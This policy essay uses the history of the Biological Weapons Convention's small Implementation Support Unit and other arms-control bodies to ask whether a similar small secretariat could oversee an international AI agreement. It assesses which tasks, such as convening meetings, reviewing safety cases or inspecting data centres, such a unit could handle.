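Writers on AI governance more often look to nuclear treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that nuclear models, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk. Critics object that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research.

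Biology laboratories all over the world also use equipment that could serve a weapons programme, and many of these laboratories belong to companies. In both respects, the BWC is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaties are. But training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, and several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control the chip supply much as nuclear treaties control fissile material. Biology has no equivalent bottleneck, so an AI agreement might be easier to verify than the BWC.

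*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) discusses the ISU directly. It compares five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the BWC. The paper examines each one's purpose, powers and decision-making, along with a case in which a state broke the rules.

Wasil and colleagues give the ISU one entry in a list of the BWC's institutions, describing it as a "small unit of three full-time staff" that gives administrative support, particularly with CBMs. The figure was out of date, because the fourth post already existed when the paper appeared, but this does not affect the argument. They blame the BWC's weakness on its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting, and they do not suggest that a larger ISU would have fixed either. Their first lesson for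 AI is that an agreement will need strong verification, possibly including on-site inspections and continuous monitoring.

### The case for starting small

The ISU's history supports a reasonable case for beginning an AI agreement with a similar unit, though neither Ord nor Wasil and colleagues argue for this.

States can agree on a small unit quickly. The 2006 Review Conference agreed to create the ISU in three weeks, along with its other business, and even the United States, which had rejected the protocol, accepted the unit.

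Governments may be just as wary of a powerful AI agency. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is similarly unlikely until the major powers see collective restraint as in their own interest. A unit that arranges meetings and circulates reports doesn't threaten any country's lead, so governments could set one up while they still disagree about other questions.

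Speed also matters because political openings are unpredictable. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged BWC members to use the attention President Trump had brought to the treaty instead of analysing the details of his proposal. Negotiators can draft the terms of a small office during such an opening, whereas an inspection system takes years.

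Low cost is a weaker argument for a small secretariat in AI than it was for the BWC, because the governments and companies with the most advanced AI could easily afford a larger staff.

The weakest part of the case is the idea that a small unit will grow. The ISU got a fourth post only after sixteen years, and that post is temporary. Its legal position also makes it hard to build on. Arms Control Law's *Biological weapons* considers whether Kazakhstan's proposed International Agency for Biological Safety could be linked to the ISU. One difficulty is that the ISU is not a formal administrative entity within the UN and depends on regular renewal. An AI agreement could provide for growth in its founding text, for example by adding posts automatically as the number of declared data centres rises. Without such a rule, every increase would need consensus, a requirement that has held back the ISU.

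### The Soviet programme as evidence

Those who treat the BWC as a warning usually point to the Soviet Union. According to Wasil and colleagues, its Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities. Ord, quoted by Thorstad, counts 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. The outside world learned the programme's scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

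Thorstad complains that Ord omits how far the programme fell short of its military aims, and cites an expert who doubts that it ever produced a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. This matters for judging how dangerous the violation was, but a depositary of the treaty still broke it on a huge scale for as long as it had been in force.

The ISU cannot be blamed for the Soviet programme, since it did not exist until fifteen years after the programme ended. A larger secretariat would probably have done no better under the same rules. A staff of three hundred with the ISU's mandate could have compiled what the Soviet government chose to declare, but could not have entered a Soviet laboratory or asked about gaps in the declarations.

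Inspectors may miss a secret programme, but they give other governments a way to act on a tip. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA then sent inspectors, found Iran in violation of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. When Pasechnik defected, by contrast, the BWC had nobody with the authority to check his account.

People who wanted a larger body for the BWC wanted it to oversee compliance. The Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006), published shortly before the ISU was created, called for an organisation smaller than the IAEA or the OPCW. It argued that only such a body would have the mandate to monitor compliance continuously and organise joint responses to possible breaches.

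Even without new powers, extra staff could have helped more governments to prepare CBMs and write national laws, and the BWC's unit would have depended less on donors, but the staff could not have established whether a declaration was true.

A subtler objection to a small unit is that it can take away the pressure for anything better. Governments can point to the new office as progress, and officials who might have pressed for inspections spend their time on its budget and mandate instead. The BWC's history fits this objection only loosely. Verification dropped off the agenda five years before the ISU existed and returned while it was in place, though nobody can say whether it would have returned sooner without the unit.

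The objection is more serious for AI because the chance to create a strong body may be brief. Hatz describes work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology, including proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. The Cold War ended those discussions after a few years. If AI produces a similar period and governments use it to set up a four-person office, they may not get another chance to create a stronger body.

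### How other treaties divide the work

A treaty can have strong verification without an international secretariat. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other. The American On-Site Inspection Agency trained inspectors, sent them to Russian sites and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. A joint commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts handled disputes. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kinds of AI development, they could use the same arrangement, and might then need only a very small joint office. Its weakness is that either side can stop taking part. Russia stopped on-site inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February.

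Treaties with many members usually can't work like this, since most governments have neither the inspectors nor the intelligence to check the others. The OPCW and the IAEA do the checking for them. The OPCW employs several hundred people and the IAEA more than two thousand. Ord's $80 million target for the BWC was roughly what the chemical treaty cost at the time.

The OPCW also has a different decision rule from the BWC. A member can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, the 41 states on the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. A single state therefore cannot block an inspection, whereas it could under the BWC's consensus rule. An AI agreement that copied the OPCW's staff numbers but kept the BWC's decision rule could have inspectors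 but let any member block their inspections.

The OPCW has not been able to enforce its findings. It found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's rights and privileges. Russian vetoes in the Security Council helped prevent stronger action.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is closer to the BWC. It has no inspectors, a small secretariat in Vienna that provides administrative support, and a consensus rule that Russia has used to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. Other members responded by adopting their own export controls outside the arrangement. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also have support units of only a few people. But armies stockpile these weapons and investigators can identify them after use, so outsiders are more likely to notice a violation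 than they would be with a pathogen or an AI model.

### Which AI tasks a small unit could do

Whether three to seven people would be enough depends on which tasks an agreement gives them. Wasil and colleagues expect the technical staff of an AI body to interpret model evaluations and assess safety cases. A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Apart from what Wasil and colleagues expect, the judgements in the table below are inferences from the ISU's record.

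| Task | Could three to seven people do it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Convening meetings | Yes | A reliable budget |
| Collecting declarations about models and data centres | Yes | Standard forms, a secure website and permission to chase late reports |
| Circulating reports of serious incidents | Yes | An agreed definition of an incident, and companies willing to report |
| Tracking the technology | Partly | A standing panel of outside experts |
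| Judging evaluations and safety cases | Only a few a year | Specialist staff, access to models and authority to disagree with a developer |
| Inspecting data centres | No | Teams of inspectors, a right of entry and technical equipment |

The ISU has done the first two tasks since it opened, but it has not been allowed to send reminders about late CBMs. Better software might let a small staff do more with the declarations it receives. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) thinks AI could strengthen reporting and laboratory oversight under the BWC. An AI secretariat could also use such tools, but if it relied on a leading company's model to examine that company's declarations, other members would have good reason to distrust the results.

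A small unit can borrow expertise to track the technology. In August 2026, the ISU and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held two dialogues on science and technology alongside the Working Group's session (UNIDIR, 2026). The dialogues covered, among other subjects, the design of the proposed science mechanism. Fifty years into the treaty's life, the ISU was still helping to design that mechanism, a pace far too slow for AI.

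Judging safety cases would take up most of a small staff's time. If an agreement covered ten developers, each developer submitted three models a year, and two reviewers spent four weeks on each model, the reviews would take 240 weeks of work a year. That is about five full-time people, not counting administrative work such as arranging meetings and answering letters. A seven-person unit could just about manage this if most of its staff were specialists, but it would have no time left for a disputed case. Reviewers who wanted to repeat a developer's tests would need much longer than four weeks.

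A secretariat close to the ISU's size could not carry out inspections. A unit of seven cannot keep a team ready to travel at short notice and also do its other work. Technology might reduce the number of inspectors needed. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that would automatically alert an international authority when it detected unauthorised code, but someone would still have to investigate the alerts and would need a right to enter the building.

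### Speed, specialists and a few powerful members

An AI secretariat with a five-year mandate like the ISU's would spend most of each cycle working from instructions that its members wrote for an earlier generation of systems. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres says that AI's builders, like governments, cannot keep up with the speed of its deployment. The members of an AI agreement would have to let a body change the technical rules between their main conferences, a power that BWC members are still arguing about.

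Recruitment would be harder too. The ISU's work mostly requires diplomatic and administrative skills, along with some knowledge of biology. A body that judged safety cases would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest that specialists may prefer a project with a positive, innovative purpose to one that only polices others, so an AI body may need to do more than enforce rules. Few specialists with other offers would accept contracts as precarious as the ISU's were in early 2017.

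Some of the work would be easier for an AI secretariat because few companies train the most advanced models. Even a small secretariat could get to know all of them, whereas thousands of laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. But the companies would not be parties to a treaty, so the secretariat would need their home states to give it access. Those few states could also cripple the agreement by staying out. The IAEA addresses this risk partly by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI body might do something similar for countries that lead in AI.

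Countries without advanced AI will want something in return for joining, as developing countries did under Article X of the BWC. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of computing power that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such help could take up much of a small unit's time, as the use of the ISU's fourth post suggests.

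### The UN's AI bodies and Guterres's proposal

The UN has two bodies concerned with AI, and neither is a treaty secretariat. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* reports that the General Assembly created both in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 appointed experts, according to UN India. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the panel's June 2026 warning that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for which governments first met in Geneva that July. According to GDN Online, the meeting was meant to discuss rules, not to produce a treaty.

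Together, these bodies cover two rows of the table, tracking the technology and convening governments, so a new unit that did only those things would add little. The panel could supply the scientific knowledge that a small secretariat lacks, but its 40 members are advisers and could not replace full-time staff who review safety cases.

At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. He also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security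 Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A unit like the ISU could circulate the incident reports but could not run the testing regime. Even with many more staff, it would not count as independent oversight, because member states would control its mandate and money, and any one of them could block a change to either. National institutes or outside laboratories might do the testing instead, while a small secretariat coordinates them and publishes the results. Governments would then have to agree on whose tests to trust, and the secretariat would need permission to report that a developer had failed one.

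The one-year deadline favours a small unit, since the BWC's members have never agreed on anything larger. The American preference for self-regulation also favours a small unit. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump brought together several technology executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. A government that takes this approach at home might accept an office that collects reports, but it would be much less likely to let international staff judge whether an American company's model is safe.
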